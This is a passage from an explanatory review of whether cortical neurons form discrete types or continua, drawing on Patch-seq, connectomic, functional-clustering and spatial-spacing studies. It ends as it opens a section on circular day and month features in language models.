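To compare gene-expression clusters with neurons' shapes and electrical behaviour, researchers need to measure all three in the same cell. Ordinary single-cell sequencing cannot do this, because it destroys most of a neuron's branches. Patch-seq avoids the problem by recording a neuron's electrical activity in a living slice of brain before sequencing its RNA. *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex* (Scala, Kobak and colleagues, 2020) reports Patch-seq measurements from more than a thousand neurons in the primary motor cortex, which helps control movement.

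### How Patch-seq works

The experimenter cuts the brain into slices 300 micrometres thick and keeps them alive in oxygenated fluid. The experimenter then seals a fine-tipped glass pipette onto a neuron's membrane, opens a connection to the inside of the cell and injects 600-millisecond pulses of current. The first pulses suppress the cell, and the current increases in small steps until the cell fires rapidly. The voltage traces show how fast the neuron can fire, how wide its spikes are and how far its voltage overshoots (rebound) when a suppressing pulse ends.

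During the recording, a tracer molecule called biocytin diffuses out of the pipette and into the neuron's branches. For inhibitory neurons, Scala and colleagues allowed 20 to 50 minutes for it to reach the far ends of the axon. They then applied gentle suction for one to five minutes to draw the cell's contents into the pipette, usually with the nucleus attached to the tip. They copied the RNA into DNA and sequenced it. Finally, they stained the slice to make the biocytin visible and traced the neuron's branches by hand under a microscope.

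The steps can interfere with one another; extracting the RNA, for example, may hinder the spread of biocytin. RNA from neighbouring cells can also contaminate the sample. Of more than 2,000 neurons recorded, 1,329 from 266 mice passed the initial quality checks and were sequenced, which detected about 9,100 genes per cell. The researchers reconstructed the shapes of 646 neurons. After they removed cells with poor sequencing results, 1,227 remained for the main analysis, 817 of them inhibitory and 410 excitatory.

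Scala and colleagues matched each cell to an existing atlas of the motor cortex rather than clustering the cells afresh. Other researchers had built the atlas by sorting dissociated cells into 90 neuronal clusters, or "transcriptomic types". Scala and colleagues assigned each cell to the cluster whose average gene expression correlated best with its own. They repeated the matching 100 times with random samples of genes, and used the share of repeats that gave the same cluster as a measure of confidence. The cells covered 77 of the 90 clusters. Since the clusters came from other cells, and from gene expression alone, the comparison tests them on data that were not used to produce them.

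### Families with distinct electrical properties

To test whether broad families differ in more than gene expression, the researchers described each neuron by 17 electrical measurements. A program found the ten other cells with the most similar measurements and assigned the neuron to the family that most of them belonged to. The assignments were mostly correct for the seven families tested. The main error was mixing up two excitatory families, intratelencephalic (IT) neurons, whose axons stay within the cerebrum, and extratelencephalic (ET) neurons, whose axons also leave it. Shape alone separated the inhibitory families less well than the electrical measurements did, but combining the two gave the best results.

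Scala and colleagues also tried to predict the electrical measurements from gene expression. Their model reduces the expression of a few genes to five weighted sums per cell and predicts all 17 measurements from those. With 25 genes, it explained 38% of the variance in cells it had not been fitted to. The first three sums were enough to separate the Pvalb, Sst, Vip and Lamp5 families of inhibitory neurons from one another and from the excitatory neurons. A version restricted to genes for ion channels, the pores that carry electrical current across the membrane, explained nearly as much, 33%. Much of this accuracy may come from differences between families, so it is weak evidence of how well genes predict the electrical behaviour of cells within one family.

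The families are mostly well separated, but a few clusters fall between them. One, named *Sst Pvalb Calb2* after genes its cells express, lies between the Sst and Pvalb families in gene expression. The program classified many of its cells as Pvalb neurons based on their electrical behaviour.

### Continuous variation within families

Clusters within a family seldom formed separate groups in their electrical properties or shape. In the Vip family, the membrane time constant (how slowly a cell's voltage responds to current) was largest in cells whose gene expression resembled that of the neighbouring Sncg family, and fell gradually towards the other end of the Vip family. Rebound varied in a similar way among the Sst neurons of layer 5 (layers are numbered from the surface of the cortex down). The Pvalb neurons of layer 5 all fire fast but differ in shape. Small shrub-like cells, wide cells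 and tall cells lay in different corners of a map of gene expression, with cells of intermediate shape between them.

To measure how closely gene expression and electrical behaviour vary together, the researchers took the 50 clusters with at least five recorded cells. They calculated two distances for every pair of clusters within the same family, 200 pairs in all. Transcriptomic distance was larger when the clusters' average gene expression in the atlas was less correlated. Electrical distance was the straight-line distance between the clusters' average electrical measurements. The two distances correlated with r = 0.60.

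In the IT family, transcriptomic distance between clusters correlated even more strongly with the difference in their average depth below the surface of the cortex (r = 0.70), though there were only eight clusters. IT neurons occupy every layer from 2 to 6, and their gene expression and depth changed together along a single curve, or one-dimensional manifold, rather than forming a separate group for each layer. Layer 5 clusters that resembled those of layers 2 and 3 lay near the top of layer 5, and those that resembled layer 6 clusters lay near the bottom.

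These correlations compare averages, so they do not by themselves show that the variation is continuous. The case for continuity depends on the individual cells between the averages. If a family consisted of three entirely separate types, at positions 0, 1 and 3 in both gene expression and electrical behaviour, the two sets of distances would correlate perfectly even with no cells in the gaps. The 200 pairs also reuse the same 50 clusters, about eight times each, so they contain less information than 200 independent comparisons. The correlations do show that the arrangement of clusters within a family is biologically meaningful, since an arrangement produced by sequencing noise would not predict how cells fire.

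Scala and colleagues therefore looked at variation inside single clusters. For each cluster with at least ten cells, they calculated

normalised variance = (mean squared distance of the cluster's cells from their own average) / (mean squared distance of all cells from the overall average)

A value of 0 means that the cells have identical measurements, and 1 means that they vary as much as the whole dataset. Some variation is unavoidable, so the researchers estimated how uniform the groups could be by running k-means on the electrical measurements, with k equal to the number of transcriptomic clusters. Many transcriptomic clusters varied substantially more than any of the k-means groups.

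The baseline is strict, however. If two transcriptomic clusters have the same normal distribution of some electrical property, each has a normalised variance of 1. K-means with k = 2 ignores the clusters and splits the combined distribution in the middle, leaving a variance of 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36, in each half. The excess over the baseline would then show only that gene expression does not sort the cells by that property, not that there is a gradient inside either cluster.

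The arrangement of variation inside a cluster is better evidence. In *Vip Mybpc1_2*, one of the more variable clusters, cells with low rebound lay close to the boundary with a neighbouring cluster in which low rebound is normal. In *Sst Pvalb Calb2*, most of the fast-firing cells were together in one part of the map. A discrete type with random variation would have its fast and slow cells mixed together. Misassigned cells could also produce an orderly arrangement near a boundary, but Scala and colleagues' example recordings all come from cells assigned with at least 95% confidence.

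Some clusters do look discrete. Chandelier cells (the cortical name for the previous section's axo-axonic cells) were isolated from other Pvalb neurons in gene expression, and one of their clusters, *Pvalb Vipr2_2*, was also electrically uniform. Another isolated cluster, *Lamp5 Lhx6*, consisted of neurogliaform cells in the deep layers. Unlike the rest of the Lamp5 family, these cells probably originate in the same part of the embryonic brain as Pvalb and Sst neurons, which may be why there are no intermediates.

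Scala and colleagues compare the hierarchy to a banana tree, whose leaves are few and big, and contrast it with the olive tree and its many little leaves. Each leaf is a family of neurons, within which gene expression, shape and firing change together along a continuum. They argue that if this is right, a complete inventory of neuron types may be unattainable, because the types are not separate entities like chemical elements. The continuous variable that Harris and colleagues found in the hippocampus is consistent with this view, at least where it varies within a group.

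They also acknowledge that some of the variation inside clusters could come from technical problems with Patch-seq or from a cell's exact position in the motor cortex. Position is the more serious concern, because it could produce a gradient in cells that are otherwise of one type. Recording at room temperature kept the cells alive for longer but changed how they fired. A smaller set of recordings at 34 °C reproduced the gradual change among Sst neurons. The thin axons of some deep neurons were hard to recover in full, and some clusters had few cells or none.

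### Somatostatin neurons: from three clusters to 73

The Sst family, named after the peptide somatostatin, shows what happens when researchers keep dividing such a leaf. Agmon and Barth (2024), in *A brief history of somatostatin interneuron taxonomy*, trace its classification back to 1889, when Carlo Martinotti described neurons in the deep cortex whose axons climb to layer 1. Later researchers found that these cells contain somatostatin, and that the family also includes cells with axons in layer 4 and a sparse group that sends long axons to other cortical areas. One of the first large single-cell sequencing studies divided the family into three clusters. The number has risen steeply since then:

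| Tissue sampled | Somatostatin clusters | Found in the cortex | All inhibitory clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual cortex | 6 | 6 | 23 |
| Visual and frontal motor cortex | about 20 | about 20 | about 60 |
| Cortex and hippocampus | 45 | 31 | 123 |
| Whole brain | 73 | 38 (mainly or only) | 1,050 (forebrain) |

Agmon and Barth remark that the number of proposed types seems to double every two years. The total has grown at roughly that rate, partly because researchers have sampled more of the brain. Within the cortex, the number of clusters most recently rose by about a quarter, from 31 to 38, though the two atlases drew the family's boundaries slightly differently. With more cells, an algorithm can also divide them more finely, as in the hippocampus, and larger SAEs likewise return more atoms.

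The 73 clusters come from *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, the whole-brain atlas with 5,322 clusters. Each cluster contains about 760 cells on average, enough to detect very small differences in gene expression. The atlas's hierarchy places every cluster in exactly one supertype, subclass and class. But the researchers also grouped the classes into seven "neighbourhoods" of related cells, some of which overlap, and kept these out of the hierarchy. A strict tree cannot put one group in two branches, which some relationships among the clusters evidently required.

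Agmon and Barth, who study these neurons experimentally, think such fine division defeats the purpose of classification, which is to reduce the complexity of a laboratory's data. In their view, a laboratory that needs 73 groups, or even 38, to explain the variation among its recordings might as well treat every cell as unique. They also suspect that many of the finest clusters are arbitrary samples from a continuous distribution, or reflect where a cell was, how active it had recently been or what state the brain was in when the cell was collected. They compare these differences to those among a plant's leaves, which can vary with sun and shade within a single species, whereas flower structure stays constant across whole families.

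Agmon and Barth would stop dividing somatostatin neurons at the supertype, the level above the cluster. The atlas of cortex and hippocampus had ten somatostatin supertypes in the cortex. Their main evidence is a Patch-seq study of the visual cortex, which combined gene expression, shape and electrical behaviour to identify 13 somatostatin types. These correspond reasonably well to the ten supertypes, and Agmon and Barth take the agreement as a sign that both schemes describe real groups.

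The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both schemes use gene expression, which guarantees some overlap. The match is also not one to one, since two supertypes share a single type in the other scheme and three others correspond to two types each. If properties change continuously across the layer 5 Sst neurons, as Scala and colleagues report, some boundaries between supertypes may be as arbitrary as those between clusters. Ten groups would still be easier to work with than 38, whether or not their boundaries are arbitrary.

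*Toward an integrated classification of neuronal cell types* describes Patch-seq recordings from over 3,700 inhibitory neurons in the mouse visual cortex, including reconstructed shapes for 350 of them. Most transcriptomic clusters occupied particular depths, and many had consistent electrical properties and shapes. This consistency supports using fine labels, which add information that the family name leaves out. It doesn't make the clusters discrete, because cells within any short stretch of a gradient are also similar.

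Connections are a more demanding test. *Layer 4 of mouse neocortex differs in cell types and circuit organization* compared somatostatin neurons in layer 4 of the visual cortex with those in layer 4 of the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. Only those in the visual cortex were Martinotti cells. The two kinds matched different clusters in an atlas with 21 somatostatin clusters, and they also had different connections. An experiment that treated all somatostatin neurons as one type would miss this difference. Ten supertypes may be enough to capture it, though, since Agmon and Barth already assign a group of neurons that target layer 4 to its own supertype.

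Fine clusters may also differ in ways that nobody has been able to measure. Agmon and Barth propose that members of a valid type should share inputs, outputs and patterns of activity during behaviour. Testing this requires a way to label or silence one type at a time, for example with mice bred so that only those cells make a fluorescent protein. Agmon and Barth list such tools for only about half of the cortical supertypes, so the lack of known differences between the finer clusters is not strong evidence that there are none. They acknowledge that detailed taxonomies help researchers choose marker genes for these tools. Also, if the atlas keeps clusters separate, a laboratory can easily merge the ones it doesn't need.

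### Cortical depth as a source of continuous variation

Some of the fine types may be one kind of neuron found at several depths. Yáñez, Messore and colleagues measured the shape and electrical behaviour of inhibitory neurons through the full thickness of the rat barrel cortex, where each column of tissue corresponds to one whisker (*Morphoelectric properties of inhibitory neurons shift gradually and regardless of cell type*, 2026 preprint). Several properties shifted gradually with depth, whatever the neuron's molecular type. According to the dissertation *On the classification of cortical inhibitory neurons* (2025), deeper neurons have larger axons and dendrites and fire at higher rates, but how much their firing slows during a sustained stimulus does not change with depth.

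Dehghani (2026), in *Interneuron Diversity Is Not Only a Taxonomy Problem*, a commentary by one of the preprint's co-authors, expresses the idea as a sum:

property of a neuron = value for its type + shift for its depth

Suppose type A fires at 20 spikes per second near the surface and type B at 40, and the shift with depth raises both rates by as much as 40 at the bottom of the cortex. A type A neuron at the bottom then fires at 60, faster than a type B neuron near the surface. Firing rate alone can't separate the types across the whole cortex, even though B fires 20 spikes per second faster than A at every depth. A clustering algorithm run on the raw measurements may split each type into shallow and deep groups. Subtracting the shift first leaves two groups, one for each type.

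The rat data showed a similar pattern. Clustering the shape and electrical measurements gave 25 groups, but only four remained after the researchers separated out the effect of depth. These four corresponded to the Pvalb, Sst, Vip and Lamp5 families. The same relationships between properties also distinguished the four families at any depth in the mouse visual cortex. Yáñez and colleagues found comparable shifts with depth in data from the mouse motor cortex and the human temporal lobe, and in electron microscope reconstructions of neurons from the mouse visual cortex. In those reconstructions, the number of synapses per neuron also increases across the layers (Yáñez, 2025, *Structural organization of inhibitory neurons is preserved across species and cortical areas*). The researchers propose that a neuron's developmental origin sets its type, and that the surroundings in which it settles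 then adjust its size and firing.

This strengthens the caveat about neurons' positions in the motor cortex study. Scala and colleagues restricted some comparisons to layer 5, which reduces differences in depth but does not eliminate them. By their measurements, layer 5 runs from 29% to 73% of the way down through the cortex, so two layer 5 neurons can differ in depth by up to 44% of the cortex's thickness. Some of the gradual change in rebound and shape could therefore come from depth.

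But subtracting depth can also erase real types. If a distinct type of neuron occurs only in the deep layers, part of what distinguishes it will look like a shift with depth, and the subtraction will remove it. This could happen often, since most transcriptomic clusters in the visual cortex occupy particular depths. The reduction from 25 groups to four shows that depth accounts for much of the finer structure, but it doesn't rule out discrete types within the four families.

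The shift may also affect some properties or families more than others. *The spike-timing-dependent plasticity of VIP interneurons in motor cortex* compared 46 Vip neurons from layers 2/3, 5 and 6 of the mouse motor cortex and detected no difference in basic electrical properties such as the firing threshold and the membrane time constant, although the cells' shapes varied with layer. With about 15 cells per layer, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and it did not compare maximum firing rates.

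Comparing cells of one transcriptomic type at different depths avoids much of this ambiguity. *Human neocortical expansion involves glutamatergic neuron diversification* makes this comparison for FREM3, a human excitatory type whose cells occupy the full depth of layers 2 and 3. Within this type, 37 of 58 measurements of shape and 9 of 18 electrical measurements correlated with depth. The expression of 790 genes also correlated with depth, so an algorithm could divide even this type into shallow and deep clusters.

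## Visual cortex neurons: checking types against shape, response and spacing

Cortical depth can split one kind of neuron into several clusters, and researchers cannot tell from gene counts alone when this has happened. In the mouse visual cortex, they have also measured the neurons' shapes, responses to images and positions in the tissue, so they can check the clusters against these. Tasic and colleagues produced an influential list of cell types in *Shared and distinct transcriptomic cell types across neocortical areas* (2018), which sorted cells from the primary visual cortex and a frontal motor area into 133 transcriptomic types.

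### Core and intermediate cells

Tasic and colleagues also tested how consistently each cell could be assigned to a type. They trained a classifier on some of the cells, used it to assign others to clusters, and repeated the procedure with different random selections. They called cells that fell in the same cluster nearly every time core cells, and those that moved between clusters intermediate cells.

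Most cells can be core cells even when the clusters are not separate. Suppose cells lie evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and a classifier divides the line into five equal pieces. If each of the four boundaries shifts by up to 0.01 in either direction between repeats, only the cells in four strips of width 0.02 ever change cluster. The other 92% are core cells, although the line has no gaps. Training on more cells would make the boundaries shift less and raise the share of core cells further. The number of intermediate cells between each pair of clusters is more informative, since it shows which clusters adjoin and which have almost nothing between them.

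Even a gap between clusters can result from which tissue was sampled. One study sampled the frontal area and the visual cortex, but not the areas between them, and found that their neuron types differ clearly in gene expression. *An atlas of cortical arealization identifies dynamic molecular signatures* notes that later researchers who sampled the areas in between found a gradual transition.

Taylor's *Revealed*, a news report on this work and a companion study, describes at least some of the newly identified types within one cortical area as differing in function as well as gene expression. These differences make it useful to distinguish those types, but they do not show how many of the 133 types have sharp boundaries.

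### Dendrite shapes in one mouse

Weis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An unsupervised map of excitatory neuron dendritic morphology in the mouse visual cortex*, looked for neuron types without using gene expression. They used a block of tissue from one adult mouse, about 1.3 × 0.87 × 0.82 millimetres, which other researchers had sliced, photographed with an electron microscope and reconstructed by computer. The block spans the primary visual cortex and two higher visual areas, and contains the cell bodies of more than 54,000 neurons. After removing inhibitory neurons, damaged reconstructions and cells cut off by the edge of the block, the team had 32,571 excitatory neurons to map.

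The researchers reduced each neuron's dendrites to a branching skeleton and trained a neural network to turn the skeleton into 32 numbers. During training, the network received two copies of the same skeleton, each altered by changes such as rotating it around the vertical axis, moving its points slightly and deleting a few branches. The network learned to give both copies similar numbers, so neurons with similar dendrites ended up close together in a 32-dimensional space. The network did not receive the neurons' depths or any expert's labels.

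Weis and colleagues then asked whether repeated clustering would find the same groups. They measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which measures how often two clusterings agree on whether a pair of cells belongs in the same group, corrected for chance. The ARI is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For comparison, they generated artificial data from 20 normal distributions, with centres and relative sizes taken from a clustering of the real neurons, and varied each distribution's spread.

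Clusterings with the correct number of groups agreed closely when the artificial groups were well separated, with an ARI of at least 0.85. When the groups overlapped heavily, agreement fell steadily as the number of clusters rose, and no number stood out as correct. The results for the real neurons resembled those for the overlapping groups. With 20 clusters, their ARI was 0.63, close to the 0.62 for artificial data with a variance of 0.5.

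That close match also limits the conclusion, because the artificial data did contain 20 groups, which overlapped too much for the algorithm to recover reliably. The real neurons could therefore form a continuum or belong to discrete types whose dendrite shapes overlap. Weis and colleagues accept that other properties might separate types that dendrites alone do not.

In their second test, they looked for gaps between neighbouring clusters. They projected the cells in each pair of clusters onto the line joining the clusters' centres and calculated the dip statistic, which is close to zero for a distribution with one peak and grows as two peaks move apart. Unlike the d′ measure used in the hippocampus, it stays low when cells spread evenly along the line are split into two clusters.

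In layers 2 to 4 and the upper part of layer 5, no neighbouring clusters were well separated. The most clearly separated neurons were the thick-tufted ET neurons in the lower half of layer 5, which made up about 17% of the layer's excitatory cells. Near-projecting neurons, which have long, sparse lower dendrites, made up another 4% and were also distinct. The remaining 80% or so varied continuously. In layer 6, two clusters of inverted and subplate neurons were distinct from the others.

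Some of the continuous variation follows almost automatically from depth. In layers 2 and 3, nearly every neuron sends a dendrite to the surface of the cortex, so deeper neurons have to be taller (the correlation between depth and height was 0.93). But deeper neurons also had narrower, smaller tufts at the top, which geometry does not require. The total length of the lower dendrites varied with no strong relation to depth, and in layer 4 the length of the upward dendrites was also unrelated to depth. A good deal of variation would therefore remain after subtracting the effect of depth.

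One difference in shape was related to how the neurons respond to images. Some neurons at the bottom of layer 4 have dendrites that don't extend into layer 5. Nearly all of these neurons are in the primary visual cortex, within about 50 micrometres of the border between the two layers. Weis and colleagues measured how far above or below the cell body each neuron's lower dendrites were centred, and tried to predict this from a model of the neuron's visual responses. The predictions correlated with the real values at 0.41. Depth alone explained 21% of the variation, and depth and visual responses together explained 28%. The gain is small, but it suggests that a neuron's position on this range of shapes is somewhat related to its function.

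All 32,571 neurons came from one mouse, so differences between animals or in the processing of their tissue cannot have filled the gaps between real types, as they can when laboratories combine cells from several mice. But data from one mouse cannot show how much mice differ, so the proportions of each group, and perhaps some of the gradients, could be peculiar to this animal.

The network's training might also have made it overlook types that differ only in a few branches, because it learned to treat a skeleton with a few missing branches as the same neuron. However, the researchers got the same overall result with another training method and with hand-designed features from earlier research. Their analysis also left out the axons, which the reconstruction had not recovered well. This is a larger omission because axons determine where a neuron sends its signals.

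### Responses to images

Neurons with similar dendrites may still function differently. The most direct way to compare their functions is to record their responses to the same images. Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues used such recordings and a method they call DECEMber to test whether neurons fall into functional types (*Learning to cluster neuronal function*, 2025).

They began with a neural network that predicts each neuron's response to an image. One part of the network, the core, is shared by all the neurons and turns the image into a set of visual features. Each neuron then has its own list of weights. Its predicted response is

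response = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Kφ_K

where each φ is the strength of a feature at the place in the image to which the neuron responds, and each w is the neuron's weight for that feature. Because all the neurons share the same features, two neurons with similar weights respond to similar patterns. The weights locate each neuron in a space of functions, much as gene counts locate it in gene space.

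In earlier models of the mouse visual cortex, the weights formed no well-separated clusters. This could mean that the neurons have no discrete functional types, or that the models had failed to find them. Nellen and colleagues therefore added a pressure towards clusters during training, which minimises

total loss = prediction loss + β × clustering loss

The number β sets the strength of the pressure. To calculate the clustering loss, the method gives each neuron a probability of belonging to each cluster. It then computes sharper target probabilities by squaring the originals and rescaling them, with a correction that stops large clusters from dominating. With two clusters of equal size, a neuron with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 gets targets of about 0.94 and 0.06. Training adjusts the neuron's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the targets, which pulls it towards the cluster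 it already resembles.

An older version of this clustering loss can reach zero without finding any groups. If all the cluster centres move to the same point, every neuron has equal probabilities for every cluster, and squaring and rescaling those probabilities leaves them unchanged. This happened in a simulation by Nellen and colleagues with two clearly separate groups of 2,000 and 500 neurons. The older loss assumes a fixed width for every cluster, which was far too large for the groups in the simulation. DECEMber instead re-estimates each cluster's centre and width after every batch of training data, and separated the two groups correctly.

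If discrete types exist, the pressure should be harmless or even helpful. The network estimates each neuron's weights from limited, noisy responses, so the weights contain errors. If all the neurons of a type do the same thing, pulling their weights towards a common centre averages out those errors and improves predictions for new images. But if they really differ, the pull erases some of the differences and makes the predictions worse.

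As a simplified case, suppose the estimate of one weight has an error with variance s², and the true values within a large cluster vary around their average with variance t². Replacing every estimate with the cluster's average changes the expected squared error from s² to t². Predictions therefore improve only if the true weights vary less than the errors in estimating them (t² < s²).

Better predictions would still have been imperfect evidence for discrete types. If the method moves each estimate only a fraction a of the way to the average, the expected squared error is

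(1 − a)²s² + a²t²

For a small enough a, this is below s² whatever t² is. A gentle pull could therefore improve predictions for neurons on a continuum too, because neighbours on a continuum resemble one another. Besides testing predictions, Nellen and colleagues trained each model three times from different random starting points and used the ARI to check whether the same neurons ended up together. If the cortex had a definite number of types, agreement between runs should peak when the number of clusters matched that number.

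They first tried the method on marmoset ganglion cells, the output neurons of the retina, which have well-established types. In one retina, the researchers had labels for 145 cells of four types (78, 40, 22 and 5 cells). Clusterings from different starting points agreed almost perfectly, with an ARI of 0.96, and closely matched the known types, even the one with five cells. Predicted and recorded responses correlated at 0.81. The evidence for discrete types in the retina is therefore that the clusters were consistent and matched known types while prediction remained accurate, rather than that prediction improved greatly.

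Nellen and colleagues grouped neurons from the primary visual cortex of seven mice into between 5 and 60 clusters. With moderate pressure, the ARI was roughly double that of ordinary clustering of the original weights, and predictions did not get worse. But the ARI had no clear peak at any number of clusters. Stronger pressure produced increasingly distinct islands of neurons in two-dimensional plots by removing real differences between neurons. Predictions got worse, and the ARI stopped improving.

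Nellen and colleagues conclude that excitatory neurons in this area probably form a functional continuum. The missing peak is better evidence for this than the decline in prediction, because the models that showed the decline had only 15 clusters. Estimates of the number of excitatory types range from 20 to 50, so even if the types were discrete, forcing them into 15 clusters would erase real differences. The retina is also an easier test, with only four labelled types, so success there does not guarantee that the method would find dozens of similar types in the cortex. The mice saw only still, greyscale images, which might not reveal differences in how neurons respond to movement or colour.

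The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* describes further evidence for this, from an unpublished analysis in which most cortical cells were unspecialised. Even so, the higher ARI shows that some groups of neurons reliably resemble one another, though the boundaries of these groups are unclear.

### Spacing between cells

In the retina, a neuron's position gives another clue to its type. Cells of the same type are spaced apart, so they cover the retina fairly evenly, but their positions depend little on where cells of other types are. Neuroscientists call this arrangement a mosaic. The mosaic hypothesis holds that cells of a true type are spaced apart in the cortex too. Wang, Koch and Sümbül (2024), in *Spatial transcriptomic data reveals pure cell types via the mosaic hypothesis*, tested this on published images of mouse brain sections in which each cell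 has a position and a cluster label from its gene expression. The labels are not based on the distances between neighbouring cells, so spacing is an independent check on the clusters.

Their measure of spacing is the L-function. To calculate it for one cluster, one counts how many other cells of the cluster lie within a distance r of a typical member, and divides the average count by the number of the cluster's cells per unit of area. This gives K(r). The L-function is

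L(r) = √(K(r)/π)

If the cells are placed at random, K(r) is the area of a circle of radius r, so L(r) equals r. L(r) is less than r if the cells are more spread apart at that distance than random placement would make them, and greater than r if they are more clustered.

Wang and colleagues model avoidance with a Strauss process, which multiplies the probability of an arrangement of cells by a number γ, between 0 and 1, for each pair closer than a chosen distance. Arrangements with more close pairs are therefore less probable. Close pairs are impossible when γ = 0, and the cells lie at random when γ = 1. They judge whether the avoidance is real by comparing the observed L-function with those of simulated baseline patterns.

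The simulated patterns have to cover the same area as the cell type. If a type occupies only one layer, its cells will look crowded compared with points scattered over the whole section, even if they are spaced apart within the layer. Wang and colleagues therefore first drew a window around the region where each cluster was common. They also excluded clusters that were too sparse or had too few reliably labelled cells.

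Of the clusters the researchers tested, all the inhibitory ones and most of the excitatory ones showed avoidance. The avoidance disappeared when the researchers combined clusters into supertypes and subclasses. They suggest that spacing could become a standard for judging whether a proposed cell type is pure or a mix of several types.

The loss of avoidance after merging is what one would expect from separate mosaics. Suppose m equally common types each form a mosaic, and their positions are independent. If K is the value for a single type, the value for the combined group is

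K/m + (1 − 1/m)πr²

If cells of the same type never come within distance r of each other, K is zero. Merging two such types gives half the close pairs expected at random, and merging ten gives 90%, which would be hard to distinguish from random placement. This weakening also helps to rule out the explanation that cells avoid each other only because two cell bodies cannot occupy the same space. That constraint would apply equally to cells of different types, so its effect should survive merging. Merging can also hide avoidance when cells of different kinds occupy different places, because the combined group then looks crowded. Wang and colleagues found such segregation at the subclass level.

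The test is much worse at detecting clusters that divide a single type. If an algorithm arbitrarily splits a mosaic in half, each cell has half as many neighbours from its own cluster, but the cluster's density also falls by half, so K does not change. Both halves still show avoidance and can pass the test, although the smaller samples make avoidance harder to detect.

For the same reason, the test does not clearly distinguish discrete types from a continuum. Neurons might avoid neighbours with similar gene expression, with the avoidance weakening gradually as the difference in expression grows. Even arbitrary clusters would then produce the pattern that Wang and colleagues found, because any narrow stretch of the continuum would show avoidance and wide stretches would show little or none. A better test could compare pairs of cells in the same cluster with pairs that straddle a cluster boundary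 but differ in gene expression by the same amount. If the cluster is a discrete type, avoidance should drop abruptly at the boundary.

Fang, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Three-dimensional single-cell transcriptome imaging of thick tissues*, found that inhibitory neurons in mouse cortex often sit right beside another neuron of the same subclass, such as Pvalb or Sst, which seems to contradict the mosaic hypothesis. They measured 242 genes in a slab 100 micrometres thick, about ten times the usual thickness. Most inhibitory neurons were about 30 micrometres from the nearest other inhibitory neuron, but a substantial share had a neighbour whose centre was less than 10 micrometres away. A cell body is about 15 micrometres wide, so these cells were pressed together tightly enough to change their shape. One proposed explanation is that they form direct electrical connections, which would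 help them fire together.

Both results can be right, because Fang and colleagues compared subclasses, while Wang and colleagues found avoidance within much finer clusters. Two touching Pvalb neurons might belong to different clusters. But if many of the pairs share a cluster, that would count against the mosaic hypothesis for inhibitory neurons. Thin sections could miss such pairs when one cell lies above the other. An image-processing program could also mistake two touching cells of the same type for one. Repeating the spacing test in thick tissue, with fine cluster labels, would address both problems.

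### Can noise make discrete types look continuous?

The 2025 version of the spacing study, in *Cell Reports*, is titled *Evidence from spatial transcriptomics for the mosaic hypothesis and pure cell types in the cortex*. Neurobriefs' *Brain Cell Types Might Be Real After All* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the study, reports avoidance between cells of the same cluster in the mouse visual cortex. More broadly, it suggests that the cells' spacing reveals real types, and that noise, including cell damage and batch differences, may have blurred them into an apparent continuum.

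Noise can blur separate types together. If an algorithm assigns cells to the wrong clusters, it mixes types, which weakens the measured avoidance. Wang and colleagues list such errors among the problems in their data, along with the projection of three-dimensional tissue onto a flat image. Avoidance that remains despite frequent wrong labels is probably stronger in the tissue than in the data.

But clusters cut from a real continuum could also pass the spacing test, so the result does not show that noise caused the continuum. Noise in RNA counts cannot explain the continuous range of dendrite shapes in the electron microscope data, which do not depend on sequencing. Dendrite tracing has errors too, but to produce this range they would have to fill the gaps in layers 2 to 4 while leaving the ET neurons of layer 5 distinct. Random noise also does not readily explain the orderly changes in firing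 within some motor cortex clusters.

Inhibitory and excitatory neurons may also differ, so part of the apparent disagreement could come from comparing different cells. Every inhibitory cluster tested showed avoidance, but only a majority of excitatory clusters did. The evidence for continuous shapes and responses in the visual cortex concerns excitatory neurons.

### Eight types of fly neuron with similar gene expression

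Discrete types can also be missing from gene expression even when the measurements are sound. The fruit fly's visual system is an example. In *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system*, Matsliah, Yu and colleagues (2024) sorted about 38,500 neurons from one fly's right optic lobe into 227 types by their connections. The optic lobe is the part of the brain that processes signals from the eye.

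The researchers described each neuron with 454 numbers, which count the synapses it receives from each of the 227 types and the synapses it makes onto each type. Neurons with similar numbers belong to the same type. Because these counts require an existing list of types, the researchers started with types that people had identified by shape. They then used the connections to split or merge these types, recalculated the counts and repeated the process.

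The list includes two groups of motion-detecting neurons, T4 and T5, with four types in each. In the adult fly, however, all eight reportedly look like a single type in gene expression. This may be because the genes that guide a neuron's connections are active mainly while the brain develops, and the connections remain after the expression of those genes changes. If so, an atlas of adult gene expression could show the eight types as one cluster, and deeper sequencing of adult cells might not separate them.

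The example weakens arguments for continuity based on gene expression alone. A group of cortical neurons with no gaps in its transcriptomes may still contain types with different connections. The zebrafish neurons that Shainer and colleagues studied pose a related problem, although the differences within their transcriptomic types may be gradual.

Sorting neurons by their connections does not guarantee discrete types either. Matsliah and colleagues checked their list by reassigning each neuron to the type with the most similar connections, and almost every neuron ended up in its original type. But points spread evenly along a line and divided into equal segments would also pass that check, because each point is closest to the middle of its own segment.

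The cell counts are more persuasive. The fly's eye has about 800 units, each with its own lens, and many types have close to 800 neurons, or about one per unit. Arbitrary divisions of a continuum would be unlikely to produce that number repeatedly. This check works best for types with one neuron per unit, but most of the newly identified types have only 10 to 100 cells.

No one has yet fully sorted the neurons of the mouse visual cortex by their connections, but the block of tissue that Weis and colleagues used contains many of the synapses needed to do so. They cite evidence from this tissue that the near-projecting neurons of layer 5 receive input from different inhibitory neurons than their neighbours do. The neurons of layers 2 to 4, whose shapes vary continuously, could also fall into distinct groups by their connections, or their connections could vary as gradually as their dendrites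 do.

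## Days and months as circles in language models

A circle in a language model's activations can keep each day of the week next to both its neighbours, while a single direction has to separate one pair, such as Sunday and Monday. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for circles and similar shapes in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two small models with public weights. They then tested whether Mistral 7B and a similar model, Llama 3 8B, use circles of days and months to answer questions.

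### Features that cannot be split

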